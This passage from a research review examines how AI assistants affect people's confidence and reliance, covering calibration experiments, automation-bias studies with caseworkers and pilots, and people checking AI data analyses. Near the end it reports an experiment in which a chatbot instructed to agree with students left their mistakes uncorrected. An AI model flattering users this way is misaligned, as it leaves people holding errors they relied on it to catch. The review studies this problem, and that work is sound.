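An overconfident person can still catch her mistakes if she is less confident when she is wrong, because she then knows which answers to check. Researchers measure this with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a person gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

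On the logic problems, the average AUC was 0.62 with ChatGPT and 0.61 without. ChatGPT users rated their confidence at 86 for right answers and 83 for wrong ones, a difference too small to be much use in practice. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, each extra 10 points of confidence went with 22% higher odds of being right, so confidence was somewhat informative there too. People's sense of which answers are weak seems to be poor even without an assistant, and neither result suggests that an assistant ruins it.

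Fernandes and colleagues also tested for the Dunning-Kruger effect. Comparing how much the top and bottom quarters overestimate themselves can mislead, because people near the top of the scale have little room to do so. They fitted a model instead. Each person has a skill level θ, which sets the share of problems they get right:

actual share = Φ(θ)

estimated share = Φ((θ + b) / σ)

Here Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a probability. The bias b raises everyone's estimate, and the noise σ represents how little people know about their own skill. A σ above 1 pulls estimates towards the middle of the scale, raising those of weak performers and lowering those of strong ones. When σ is 1, everyone's estimate shifts by the same amount on the θ scale, and the researchers count the Dunning-Kruger effect as absent.

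In the second study, σ was 1.53 without AI and 1.13 with it, and the researchers could not distinguish 1.13 from 1. The bias was 0.75 without AI and 0.63 with it. Putting these values into the model gives the following estimates.

| Actual score | Estimated score without AI | Estimated score with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.8 | 14.2 |
| 16 | 17.0 | 18.1 |

The weaker person overestimates by 2.8 points more than the stronger one without AI, and by 2.1 points more with it. This is a smaller change than "the effect disappeared" implies, and in the raw data the lowest-scoring quarter of ChatGPT users still overestimated themselves more than the highest-scoring quarter. Scores also varied less with ChatGPT because everyone drew on the same source, so there were fewer real differences in skill to misjudge. Koch's argument about decoupling relies on this result, which is fairly weak support for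 it.

People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores more, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.20 in the two studies, which account for about 4% of the variation in overestimation between people. Because people rated their own knowledge, the result may only mean that those who rate themselves generously on one question do so on the next. It gives no reason to think that teaching people about AI would make them overconfident, or that it would help much.

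Shaw and Nave found that trust in AI made a larger difference. In their pooled data, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. People who scored higher on a two-minute reasoning test, or who said they enjoyed hard thinking, were better at resisting wrong advice. These traits don't correspond closely to the two kinds of novice, and reasoning ability would probably help less in reading a register than in solving a brain-teaser.

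### Money, feedback and time pressure

If people accept wrong advice because nothing is at stake, paying them for right answers should make them accept less of it. In their last three experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues offered some people 10 cents for each right answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one, and paid nothing for declining. Under this rule, people gain money on average by answering only when they are more likely to be right than wrong.

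But in Study 2, people with AI declined just 2% of the questions and got 17% right. Under the payment rule, that works out to an average loss of 38 cents over six questions, compared with 7 cents for people without AI and nothing for anyone who declined every question.

Payment had some effect, reducing requests for advice from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six questions and raising the share of right answers among people with AI from 10% to 17%. Reminding people of the payment before every question had a clearer effect on how often people declined.

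| Share of questions declined (Study 3) | No money | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 32% | 41% |
| With AI | 2% | 8% |

Before collecting the data, the researchers registered the hypothesis that money would make people decline more often and that AI would weaken this effect. The data did not support this hypothesis in any of the three experiments. In Study 2, money barely increased declining even among people without AI, so there was little effect for AI to weaken. In Study 3, money raised declining by 9 points without AI and by 6 points with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. In Study 4, where the advice appeared automatically, the corresponding increases were 5 and 6 points.

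AI and money acted more or less independently. AI lowered the rate of declining by about 30 points, and money raised it by a few. The registered prediction does even worse in proportional terms, because in Study 3 money more than quadrupled the rate among people with AI but raised it by only about a quarter among people without. It is mildly encouraging that people who use an assistant still respond to the cost of being wrong.

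Money probably helped so little because it gives people a reason to doubt the advice but no way to tell which advice is wrong. People can't work out a fact such as the colour of a cartoon turtle by thinking harder. The experiments did not record whether people looked anything up.

Incentives had a larger effect in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every problem whether their answer was right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group. They also accepted right advice slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they had become more selective and not just more suspicious. The experiment always combined money with feedback, so it can't separate their effects. The smaller effect in the film experiments, which offered money but no feedback, hints that feedback accounted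 for much of the improvement. But effort also helps with brain-teasers in a way that it doesn't with film questions, which could explain the difference just as well.

Even with money and feedback, people were less accurate when the chatbot gave wrong advice. On the one problem that people solved without the chatbot, accuracy was 42% in the control group and 64% in the group with money and feedback. On problems with wrong advice, it was 31% and 46%. Wrong advice was therefore associated with a drop of about 12 points in the control group and 19 points in the group with money and feedback.

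In the second experiment, a 30-second limit cut unaided accuracy from 47% to 33%, but it did not make people who consulted the chatbot noticeably more likely to follow its wrong answers (72% with the limit and 75% without). Regular users who received correct advice still got 71% of the problems right under the limit, well above the 47% that people managed unaided with no limit. A journalist on a deadline therefore has good reason to use an assistant, and the experiment gives little sign that the deadline would make her accept more of its mistakes.

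Work with institutional records differs from both kinds of task. Like a film detail, the meaning of R can't be worked out by reasoning, but it can be looked up in a codebook or checked with a short query. Feedback is usually slow or absent. A newcomer who publishes a list of 600 households may hear about the reversals weeks later from an angry tenant, or may never hear about them.

### Confidence about working alone

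People can be confident in an answer they got with an AI assistant without believing they could have found it themselves. Experiments that measure people's confidence in their unaided ability give different results, with AI sometimes lowering that confidence.

In *AI Assistance and Metacognitive Calibration*, a doctoral thesis at East Texas A&M University, Ballotti (2026) had students watch a statistics lecture and then do practice problems. Some had AI throughout, some got it after a delay, and some never had it. They then predicted how they would do on a test without help. Students who had AI throughout predicted significantly lower scores than students who never had it. Practising with AI also harmed test performance, so the lower predictions may not have been better calibrated. Ballotti did not find the overconfidence that earlier research on outside help had led researchers to expect,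 perhaps because students were told plainly in the question that they would not have help.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes an experiment in which 704 people predicted their scores on a final test of six questions. On average, people in the group without AI scored 0.93 questions higher than they had predicted, and people who had an ordinary assistant scored 0.53 higher. The differences across the experiment's five groups were not statistically significant, either in this gap or in how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (an average AUC of 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with it).

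The experiment is better evidence that any effect was small than that AI improves calibration. The AI group's predictions were closer to its scores, but when people start out underestimating themselves, raising their confidence brings their predictions closer to their scores until it goes too far. Convincing evidence that ordinary AI advice improves calibration is hard to find, and the slider ratings on the logic problems may be the closest to it.

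The timing of help may matter more than whether people get it. *Harder Than You Think* (Fisher and Oppenheimer, 2021) reports eight experiments with 2,440 people on memory and problem-solving tasks. People judged their own abilities more accurately when outside help came after a delay, or when they had to actively choose to receive it. A delay may give people time to discover what they can't do, and asking for help may make it harder to forget that they needed it.

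The AI experiments offer little support for relying on active choice. In Marcoccia and colleagues' Study 3, people had to request advice before seeing it, while in Study 4 it appeared automatically. Without money at stake, the rate of declining to answer fell to 2% when people had to ask for advice and to 1% when they didn't. People also chose whether to consult Shaw and Nave's chatbot, and their confidence still rose. These experiments measured people's confidence in their answers, or their willingness to answer, rather than their judgement of their own ability, so they don't contradict Fisher and Oppenheimer. They do suggest that an "ask the assistant" button won't by itself keep a newcomer cautious.

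Delaying access to AI has been only partly tested. In Ballotti's thesis, students who got AI after a delay did not predict significantly different scores from those who never had it, and the delay did not significantly benefit their learning. The equivalent for someone reading a register would be to write down what she thinks R means before opening the assistant, which none of these experiments tested.

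### From engineered errors to a mostly accurate assistant

Researchers can plant errors to see what people do when an assistant is wrong. This method can't measure the overall effect of an assistant that is usually right, because that effect depends on how often the assistant errs.

Shaw and Nave's first experiment can be used to estimate roughly how people's accuracy would change with their chatbot's accuracy. If the chatbot were right on a share q of the problems, and people still consulted it as often, followed it as readily and felt as confident (77.0%), their accuracy would be 31.5 + 39.5q percent. It would range from 31.5% if the chatbot were always wrong to 71.0% if it were always right.

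| Chatbot right | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% | 19.5 points |
| 25% | 41.4% | 35.6 points |
| 50% | 51.3% | 25.8 points |
| 66% | 57.6% | 19.4 points |
| 90% | 67.1% | 10.0 points |

By this calculation, a chatbot that is right less than about 36% of the time makes people less accurate and more overconfident. Between about 36% and 66%, it makes them more accurate but also more overconfident. Above 66%, it makes them more accurate and less overconfident. On the logic problems, ChatGPT was right 68% of the time and overconfidence hardly changed. This is consistent with the upper threshold, but the tasks are too different for it to be strong evidence. Using confidence figures from the third experiment would put that threshold closer to 54%. The calculation assumes that people treat good and bad assistants the same way. In practice, they would probably rely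 more on the better one, which would raise their accuracy and their confidence.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer assistants make fewer mistakes on tasks like these. In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues put their film questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models were often right, but they gave three different wrong answers to the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. For most everyday questions, then, a current assistant may well be above the threshold, and people who use it may be better calibrated than people who don't.

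The remaining errors are likely to be concentrated among facts that little has been written about, such as the meaning of a code in one city's housing register. Suppose a newcomer asks the assistant 100 questions about the register. Ninety need only arithmetic, and the assistant gets 95% of them right. The other ten depend on codes such as R, and it gets 25% of them right. Its overall accuracy is 88%, far above the threshold, and by the same calculation her average overconfidence would fall to about 11 points. Her overconfidence on the ten questions about codes would be about 36 points.

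## Experiments on automation bias, including public officials

Researchers who study automation bias distinguish two mistakes people make when an aid fails. A commission error is following the aid's wrong advice, and an omission error is missing something because the aid did not flag it. If an assistant wrongly writes that R marks a repeat payment, a newcomer who believes it makes a commission error. If the assistant adds up every row, returns 600 households and never mentions the code column, she makes an omission error by accepting the list.

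Omission errors probably do more harm with institutional records. A newcomer who reads a false statement about R at least learns that R exists, so she can doubt the statement, look R up or ask a caseworker. If the assistant never mentions R, she has to think of reversals unprompted, which is hard for a domain novice. The experiments on logic problems, brain-teasers and films could not detect such errors, because participants always had the question in front of them and only the answer could be wrong.

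### Benefits staff working with language models

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, ran the experiment closest to this setting. They gave 125 caseworkers 45 multiple-choice questions each about the rules for food stamps, a US programme that helps poor households buy food. The caseworkers worked at Los Angeles nonprofits, advising applicants rather than deciding claims, and had four years' experience on average. The questions covered points that government staff tend to get wrong. Thirty-one caseworkers worked alone, and 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers fixed the suggestions in advance so that each person's chatbot had an accuracy between 53% and 100%.

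| Chatbot's suggestions right | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Even the worst chatbots helped caseworkers on average, but individual wrong suggestions made them less accurate. On the 35 questions where at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, they got 38% right alone, 73% right with a correct suggestion and about 20% right with a wrong one. By these figures, a chatbot needs to be right on roughly 34% of such questions to do more good than harm. That is close to the 36% estimated above for brain-teasers, though this may be a coincidence.

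The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, practically zero. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions. Their agreement with the suggestions did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots, or between early and late questions.

This experiment applies to institutional records better than a brain-teaser does, because a person has to know or look up the meaning of a benefit rule, just as they do the meaning of R. The caseworkers were also partly domain novices, since each covers many programmes and only 4% called themselves very familiar with the material. But the researchers asked them not to use Google or other tools, so we can't tell from the experiment how many would have checked a doubtful suggestion. Every question also listed the right answer among its options, whereas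 a register gives no such list for the meaning of a code. And because a suggestion always appeared, omission errors could not occur.

There is less evidence on officials who decide claims. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) built a tool for staff who rule on unemployment benefits in Colorado. It read a claim, suggested follow-up topics and drafted questions for the worker or the employer. Eight adjudicators handled past claims, using the tool in some weeks but not others, and produced 788 drafts. Senior colleagues then compared drafts without knowing which had involved the tool.

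All eight adjudicators rated the tool useful, but it saved an average of four seconds per claim, a difference that chance could easily explain, and reviewers showed no clear preference for the drafts written with it. The exceptions were two adjudicators who said the tool often helped them find new topics. Reviewers rated their unaided drafts below their colleagues', but the gap disappeared when they used the tool. Two people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the result is consistent with an assistant supplying what less thorough officials leave out. The trial did not include planted bad suggestions or a count of the topics the tool missed. It does show that users' ratings of an assistant, even when unanimous, are poor evidence that their work has improved.

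### The cockpit experiments

The best measurements of omission errors are more than 25 years old. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) found that people flying a simulated aircraft without a computer aid outperformed people who had a very reliable but imperfect one. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment.

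Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half had an aid that announced these events. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a false instruction on another six. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that the gauges and the map were always right.

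| Events | Number | Handled correctly without aid | Handled correctly with aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Aid wrong | 6 | About 6 | 2.1 |
| All | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

The "about 6" follows from the other figures in its column. The researchers counted any response to a silent event as noticing it, a looser standard than they used for ordinary events.

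Students with the aid did better over the whole task, by five events in 100, although Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) treated the result as grounds for alarm about modern cockpits. The same students did much worse on the twelve events where the aid failed. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six events where it gave no prompt, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. An assistant that handles arithmetic well but record codes badly could likewise improve the work overall while making it worse on the rows that determine who is accused.

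Overestimating the aid's accuracy doesn't explain these errors. On average, students thought its instructions were correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They still followed an average of 3.92 of its six false instructions, although accurate gauges were on the same screen.

In a second experiment, Skitka tried to prevent both kinds of error among 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Skitka told some that they could verify the aid's instructions, some that they had to, and some that people with such aids tend to make omission and commission errors. Half also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

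| Training | Commission errors out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Told they could verify | 3.84 |
| Told they must verify | 3.31 |
| Taught about both kinds of error | 2.59 |

Teaching people about the errors was the only intervention that clearly reduced commission errors. Neither working in pairs nor the prompt made a difference. Nothing Skitka tried reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. One likely reason is that people told to verify can only check the information they are given. A newcomer who checks every sentence of an assistant's answer will not discover R if no sentence mentions it.

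The size of the omission effect may not carry over to institutional records. The students caught nearly everything without the aid because they had practised the task and could see each gauge move. A newcomer to a housing register might miss R even without an assistant. The harm from an assistant's failure to mention R is therefore the number of people who would have noticed R without the assistant, minus the number who notice it with the assistant. If 30 newcomers in 100 would stop to check the code column when writing their own query, but only ten do when an assistant writes it, the assistant has caused 20 of the 90 omission errors. In the earlier model, these added errors lower a, the chance that the domain assumptions are right.

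Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this kind of research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and attributed the errors to how people divide their attention. When several tasks compete for attention, people become complacent and stop watching the one the machine seems to have covered. This happens to experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not fix it.

On this account, a newcomer reading a single answer at her desk should be at less risk than a student pilot with a joystick. Her situation is closer to the pilot's when she drafts an article while an assistant runs a dozen queries for it. A deadline alone may not have the same effect. Shaw and Nave's brain-teaser experiment gave people a time limit but no second task, and the limit did not make them noticeably more likely to accept wrong answers.

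### Selective deference

Officials are no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than from a human expert. Public administration researchers tested this by showing participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and they were no more likely to follow it than those who believed it came from a human expert. A second experiment gave the same result, but participants were more willing to accept a prediction of low performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. This effect of ethnicity did not appear when the researchers repeated the design with civil servants, so the evidence for it is mixed.

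These experiments compare how people treat advice from an algorithm and advice from an expert. Even if they show that people treat the two alike, people could still be trusting both too much.

In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested Dutch police officers with a mock system that predicted crime. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own intuition, and explaining the recommendations did not change how much they trusted them. Relying on intuition protects an officer whose intuition is sound, and it may protect an experienced caseworker who already knows what R means. A newcomer has no professional judgement about the register, only a first reading, and if that reading is "R is a repeat payment", the newcomer will not question an assistant that agrees.

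People can also defer to AI advice regardless of its quality. According to EU Policy Lab (2025), personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice were just as likely to follow a system designed to be fair as one that was not. The Los Angeles caseworkers were similarly insensitive to the accuracy of the advice they received. Both results mean that people chose poorly which advice to accept and which to refuse, not that they accepted all of it.

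### Novices and experts

Experiments on automation bias differ in whether they measure expertise in AI, in the task or in the institution. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with a human or AI aid, and related their choices to their knowledge and experience of AI. People with the least experience were slightly averse to the algorithm. People with a little experience relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect.

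If the pattern holds for AI assistants, someone who has used one for a few weeks may be more at risk than someone who never has. But knowledge of AI is different from knowledge of the subject at hand, such as aircraft or housing aid.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Everyone identified an aircraft, saw advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and then had the chance to change their answer, so the researchers could measure directly how the advice changed people's minds. The cadets were better than the public at judging when to trust the algorithm. Their training in using AI may be the reason, but the groups differ in many other ways, and the researchers say they can't prove it.

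Experience with a task gives uneven protection against automation bias. Wrong recommendations made radiologists of every experience level less accurate at reading mammograms, and the least experienced were the most likely to follow them. But experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than others. In Gosciak and colleagues' experiment, years of experience were only weakly linked to accuracy.

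People who know more also stand to lose more from a wrong suggestion. When most caseworkers would have answered a question correctly on their own, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds, although this rests on only four questions. If 75% would be right alone, a wrong suggestion lowers accuracy by about 50 points and a right one raises it by at most 25, so the chatbot must be right on at least two-thirds of such questions to avoid lowering accuracy overall. On hard questions, where 22% were right alone, a wrong suggestion could lower accuracy by at most 22 points and a right one raised it by 45, so the chatbot needs to be right only about a third of the time. An assistant that is mediocre at codes could therefore make newcomers more accurate and experienced caseworkers less accurate.

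### Rejecting right advice

Automation bias is a form of overreliance, which means following wrong advice. Underreliance, which means rejecting correct advice, can cause more errors. Caseworkers whose chatbots were 96–100% accurate still got about 24% of their answers wrong. Wrong suggestions can explain at most four of those 24 percentage points, so at least 20 came from rejecting correct suggestions. Even with a perfect chatbot, caseworkers got only 65% of the hard questions right.

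Gosciak and colleagues call this gap the "AI underreliance plateau". They also cite earlier research in which a person and an AI working together tended to do worse than the better of the two alone. People can still do better with AI than without it, as the caseworkers in their own study did. Those caseworkers gained 21 points on average from having suggestions, although the ones with the best chatbots would have gained more by copying every answer.

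Studies of older systems report similar problems with human discretion. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes that people usually misjudge when to depart from an algorithm's advice, and that American judges often do so in harmful ways. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) suggests that the type of task and the degree of automation determine whether people comply too much or too little.

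Underreliance can also produce a confident wrong inference. Suppose the assistant correctly writes that R marks a reversal, but the newcomer has already pictured a headline about 600 households and dismisses the explanation as an excuse for the city. She has shown no automation bias, but her list is just as wrong. A warning that lowered her trust in the assistant would make this worse, as Gosciak and colleagues caution about warnings in general.

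Improving the aid may not prevent overreliance either. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The caseworkers, by contrast, agreed with good and bad chatbots about equally often. But they used their chatbot for only 45 questions, and months of good answers might have made them less attentive.

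### From an alert to an interpretation

An assistant's interpretation, with reasons attached, is harder to score than a cockpit aid's discrete alert, which researchers can check against a gauge known to be right. If the assistant writes that the total "includes all transaction types", a researcher would have to decide whether that sentence flags R. An attentive caseworker would notice the hint, but a newcomer would probably miss it.

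The experimenters also planted the simulator's six silent events, so they knew everything that could be missed. The list of 600 households depends on what R means, whether reversals can post a month late, how the city defines a household, and other assumptions that nobody has written down. Without a complete list of what the assistant should have mentioned, nobody can calculate its omission rate. An experimenter can plant one trap, such as R, and count who finds it, but that gives a rate only for that trap.

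The user's position also differs. The students had accurate gauges beside the aid, while a newcomer's nearest equivalent is a codebook that she may not know exists. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that language models give advice in the same voice in every field, and that users who cannot verify claims in a particular field have little means of judging that advice. But the newcomer can ask an assistant what R means, whereas the students could not question the cockpit aid. The old experiments are therefore a good guide to the kinds of error to expect, but not to how often they will occur.

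These experiments also don't show whether people were overconfident, because people can follow advice without feeling sure of it.

| Newcomer | Follows the assistant | Correct | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Always | 5 of 10 | 50% | None |
| Eli | Always | 5 of 10 | 90% | 40 points |
| Fay | Never | 3 of 10 | 80% | 50 points |

Dana and Eli rely on the assistant equally, but only Eli is overconfident. Fay shows no automation bias and is the most overconfident of the three. Horowitz and Kahn expected people with less confidence in their own ability to rely more on an aid, so the people who follow an assistant most may be those who were least confident in their own ability to begin with.

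Gosciak and colleagues measured what caseworkers thought of the chatbot, and Skitka measured what students thought of the aid, but people can have a low opinion of an aid and still be very confident in an answer. To study omission errors, a researcher would have to ask a newcomer how sure she is of the final count of households, and then check whether she opened the codebook. Asking how far she trusts what the assistant told her about R wouldn't help, because it told her nothing about R.

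## Studies of people analysing data with an assistant

Unlike a caseworker choosing among listed answers, a newcomer analysing a register has to decide what to ask, and the finished analysis may not show that she left something out. Researchers have watched people work with AI analyses in marketing, machine learning, government and biology, mostly in small groups. No published experiment seems to have given newcomers an agency's own records and compared those with an assistant to those without.

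### Marketing professionals judging finished analyses

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development to look for faults in eight AI analyses. None had professional experience in programming or data science, but all used marketing data at work at least once a month. The data covered 27 weeks of sales and marketing at a fictional TV company. An older model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote and ran code for each task, but participants never saw the code. They read a plain-language account of the methods and results, which the researchers had checked by hand against the code.

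The survey encouraged participants to be sceptical. A highlighted note with each task warned that the AI often made mistakes, some of which might be hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before criticising it. The three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of $8 in pay.

Even so, participants did not consistently catch any of the flaws. Many were caught by only one participant, and everyone missed some that could have led to a bad business decision. For example, in a task about maximising sales, the AI considered only levels of advertising and other inputs that the company had already tried, and none of the ten participants objected. An analyst could defend that choice because the data contain no evidence about higher spending, so what counted as a flaw depended partly on the researchers' judgement.

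Readers noticed mistakes in the text more often than omissions. When the task was to add new variables that might help predict sales, nobody named the ones the AI should have included. Skitka's students missed unannounced events while they were busy with a joystick, but the readers here had no second task, and their instructions asked them to list omitted steps as well as errors.

In the omission most relevant here, the AI ignored holidays when explaining why sales suddenly peaked on certain dates. Most of the marketing professionals didn't mention holidays either, although they know that holidays affect sales. Virk and Liu conclude that people struggle to apply what they know when it is buried in an unfamiliar technical account. If so, a caseworker with twenty years at the housing office could read "we summed the payments for each household" and not think of reversals, although she deals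 with them every week.

Virk and Liu also argue that overconfidence can't explain these failures, because they warned participants, told them to look for mistakes and paid them for good performance. Their evidence doesn't establish this, since they report no measure of how sure participants were, and someone who looks hard for mistakes and finds none may end up more confident. In several cases, participants found no problems and said they were satisfied with the analysis.

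The survey also had no group that analysed the data without AI, so it shows that these readers were poor at checking an analysis, but not that the assistant made their conclusions worse. A current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but people would be no better at spotting the ones that remain.

### Showing the steps

In a second survey, Virk and Liu tested two possible reasons why people miss flaws. Readers may overlook a decision buried in a paragraph, or they may notice it but be unable to think of an alternative. Eighteen new participants read analyses laid out in clear steps. For half of the tasks, each step also came with two alternative methods.

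The clearest result came from a question about how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. The AI had tested only $1,000.

| How the analysis appeared | Readers who noticed that the AI had tested only one price |
|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraphs (first survey) | 5 of 10 |
| Clear steps | 8 of 9 |
| Clear steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

The difference between 8 of 9 and 5 of 10 is weak evidence that clear steps help. Groups this small would differ at least that much about one time in seven even if the layout made no difference. This was also the only flaw for which clear steps made a substantial difference. The layout was not the only thing that changed, because the AI had also written new analyses for the second survey.

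Readers who saw alternatives found the most flaws in four of the tasks, but in three others they found fewer flaws than readers who saw only the steps. Where alternatives helped, the flaws people found were not directly related to the alternatives shown. The alternatives may have encouraged readers to think harder in general, but some readers found them too technical.

For the housing register, a step-by-step answer might describe selecting the rows for March, adding up the amounts for each household, and listing the totals above $900. A careful reader could catch a wrong month or limit, but she would have no reason to think of code R, because the assistant's mistake was leaving out a step.

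Showing readers where each figure comes from might help. Law, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, built a chatbot that analyses records of what visitors do on a website. If it writes that 31.3% of users abandoned their purchase, a reader may wonder whether that means 31.3% of all visitors or of those who had put something in their basket. Holding the cursor over the figure opens a panel that shows which visits the chatbot selected and how it calculated the number.

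Law and colleagues tested these panels in two experiments, each with 90 people. When every claim was correct, people with panels rated the claims as more accurate than people with no explanation did. When some claims were wrong, people with panels rated those claims as less accurate than people with either the underlying code or no explanation did. The panels therefore seem to have raised belief in correct claims and lowered it in wrong ones, which a general warning would be unlikely to do.

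The researchers planted the errors in the wrong claims, so the result may not extend to a calculation that is correct but based on a misread code. In the housing example, a panel would show that the $2,700 came from three amounts of $900. That might make a newcomer curious, but the panel would reveal the problem only if it also displayed the code beside each amount.

### Agents that do the whole analysis

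Virk and Liu's participants judged work that someone else had requested. In the employee-departure study described earlier, Ma and colleagues watched 20 professionals direct an AI agent themselves for 30 minutes. Eleven built circular models, and none of them noticed the circularity. Only two participants, both experienced data scientists, recognised or deliberately avoided the problem.

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants what they had built, including which variables the model used and how it defined a departure. The eight people with more data-science expertise scored 51% on average. Ten of the twelve with less expertise got far enough to be scored, and they averaged 22%. Three of the more expert participants and five of the less expert ones could not say whether the data recorded who had left, although the written brief stated that it did not.

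Participants with high understanding completed less of their notebooks, 30% on average compared with 76% for the rest. One designer pasted in the brief, then asked the agent whether the result met all the requirements. The notebook got full marks for completeness, but the designer scored zero for understanding. A notebook can contain everything the brief asked for and still rest on circular reasoning, so an agent's check against the brief does not test the assumptions.

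This study comes closer than Virk and Liu's to measuring overconfidence. People who were more comfortable delegating to AI before the session were more confident in their output afterwards (a correlation of 0.68), but graders did not rate their work as more valid or more complete. The result is only suggestive because the study had 20 participants, and we can't calculate overconfidence by subtracting a grade from a confidence rating on a survey scale. But if a newcomer's confidence mostly reflects how she feels about AI, it won't help her decide which results to check.

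Participants were also poor judges of how closely they supervised the agent. Before the task, seven of the twelve novices described themselves as more hands-on than the researchers then observed, and none described themselves as less hands-on. They were describing their usual work, so the unfamiliar task may explain some of the difference.

The assistant may not have created all of these weaknesses. In a later exercise without AI, the same people reviewed a flawed notebook. More than half raised most of the problems visible in the text, but almost nobody caught the ones that required comparing a statement with the output behind it. For example, nobody objected when the notebook reported correlations of about −0.005, which is practically zero, and then explained what a negative correlation would mean. Ma and colleagues had no group that did the main task without an assistant, so their study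 can't show how much the assistant added to the problem.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which management consultants worked on a business case with or without GPT-4. They received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company staff. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the notes contained details that changed the right recommendation. About 84% of consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those with GPT-4.

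GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model would probably make better use of the notes. The task still resembles analysing a register whose figures can't be understood without its codebook, though the consultants had the notes.

### An assistant that agrees with novices

An assistant could raise a novice's confidence by agreeing with them, among other ways. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of agreement on a practical task. They gave 24 undergraduates two faulty machine-learning programs to repair, each with four planted errors. For example, the training data for a program meant to identify people with high incomes contained ten times as many people of one kind as of the other. Each student repaired one program with a chatbot instructed to agree with them and the other with a chatbot that lacked this instruction and usually corrected their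 mistakes. The researchers varied which chatbot students used first.

The students had 10 to 15 minutes for each program. Bo and colleagues scored the repairs as a share of the possible improvement, where 0% meant no better than the faulty program and 100% meant as good as the researchers' repaired version. Students averaged 49.3% with the correcting chatbot and 4.8% with the agreeable one, which was not distinguishable from no improvement.

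The researchers also asked students to rate 12 statements about the program before and after using each chatbot, on a scale from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The correcting chatbot moved their confidence towards the right answers, especially on statements they had first got wrong. The agreeable chatbot produced no significant change. The number of statements students got right did not differ significantly between the chatbots, so the main difference was in how strongly students held right and wrong beliefs.

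These results show that the agreeable chatbot failed to correct students' mistakes, not that it made students more confident in them. This is a weaker finding than the paper's title suggests. Because no group worked alone, we can't tell whether students would have done better with no chatbot than with the agreeable one.

Most students did not realise that one chatbot was more agreeable. Twelve noticed no difference between the two, and five noticed a difference only in things like formatting or tone. They rated both chatbots about equally helpful and reliable. One student who did worse with the agreeable chatbot blamed their own uninformed questions. Another rejected accurate advice that a model was overfitting (learning quirks of its training data that don't apply to new cases) and then rated the chatbot less reliable.

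The study's design probably made the difference between the chatbots larger than it would be in ordinary use, because students wrote down their theories first and the researchers encouraged them to begin with those. In earlier trials, when people just asked what was wrong with the code, the two chatbots behaved much alike. This suggests that a newcomer who asks "What does R mean?" is at less risk than one who asks "R is a repeat payment, isn't it?"

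The correcting chatbot also had help from another model, which had the list of planted errors, identified each student's misconceptions and passed them on to the chatbot. An assistant looking at a city's housing register has no such list. Without information on what R means, it can't correct a newcomer who misreads R, even if it has no tendency to flatter.

### A trial in a government department

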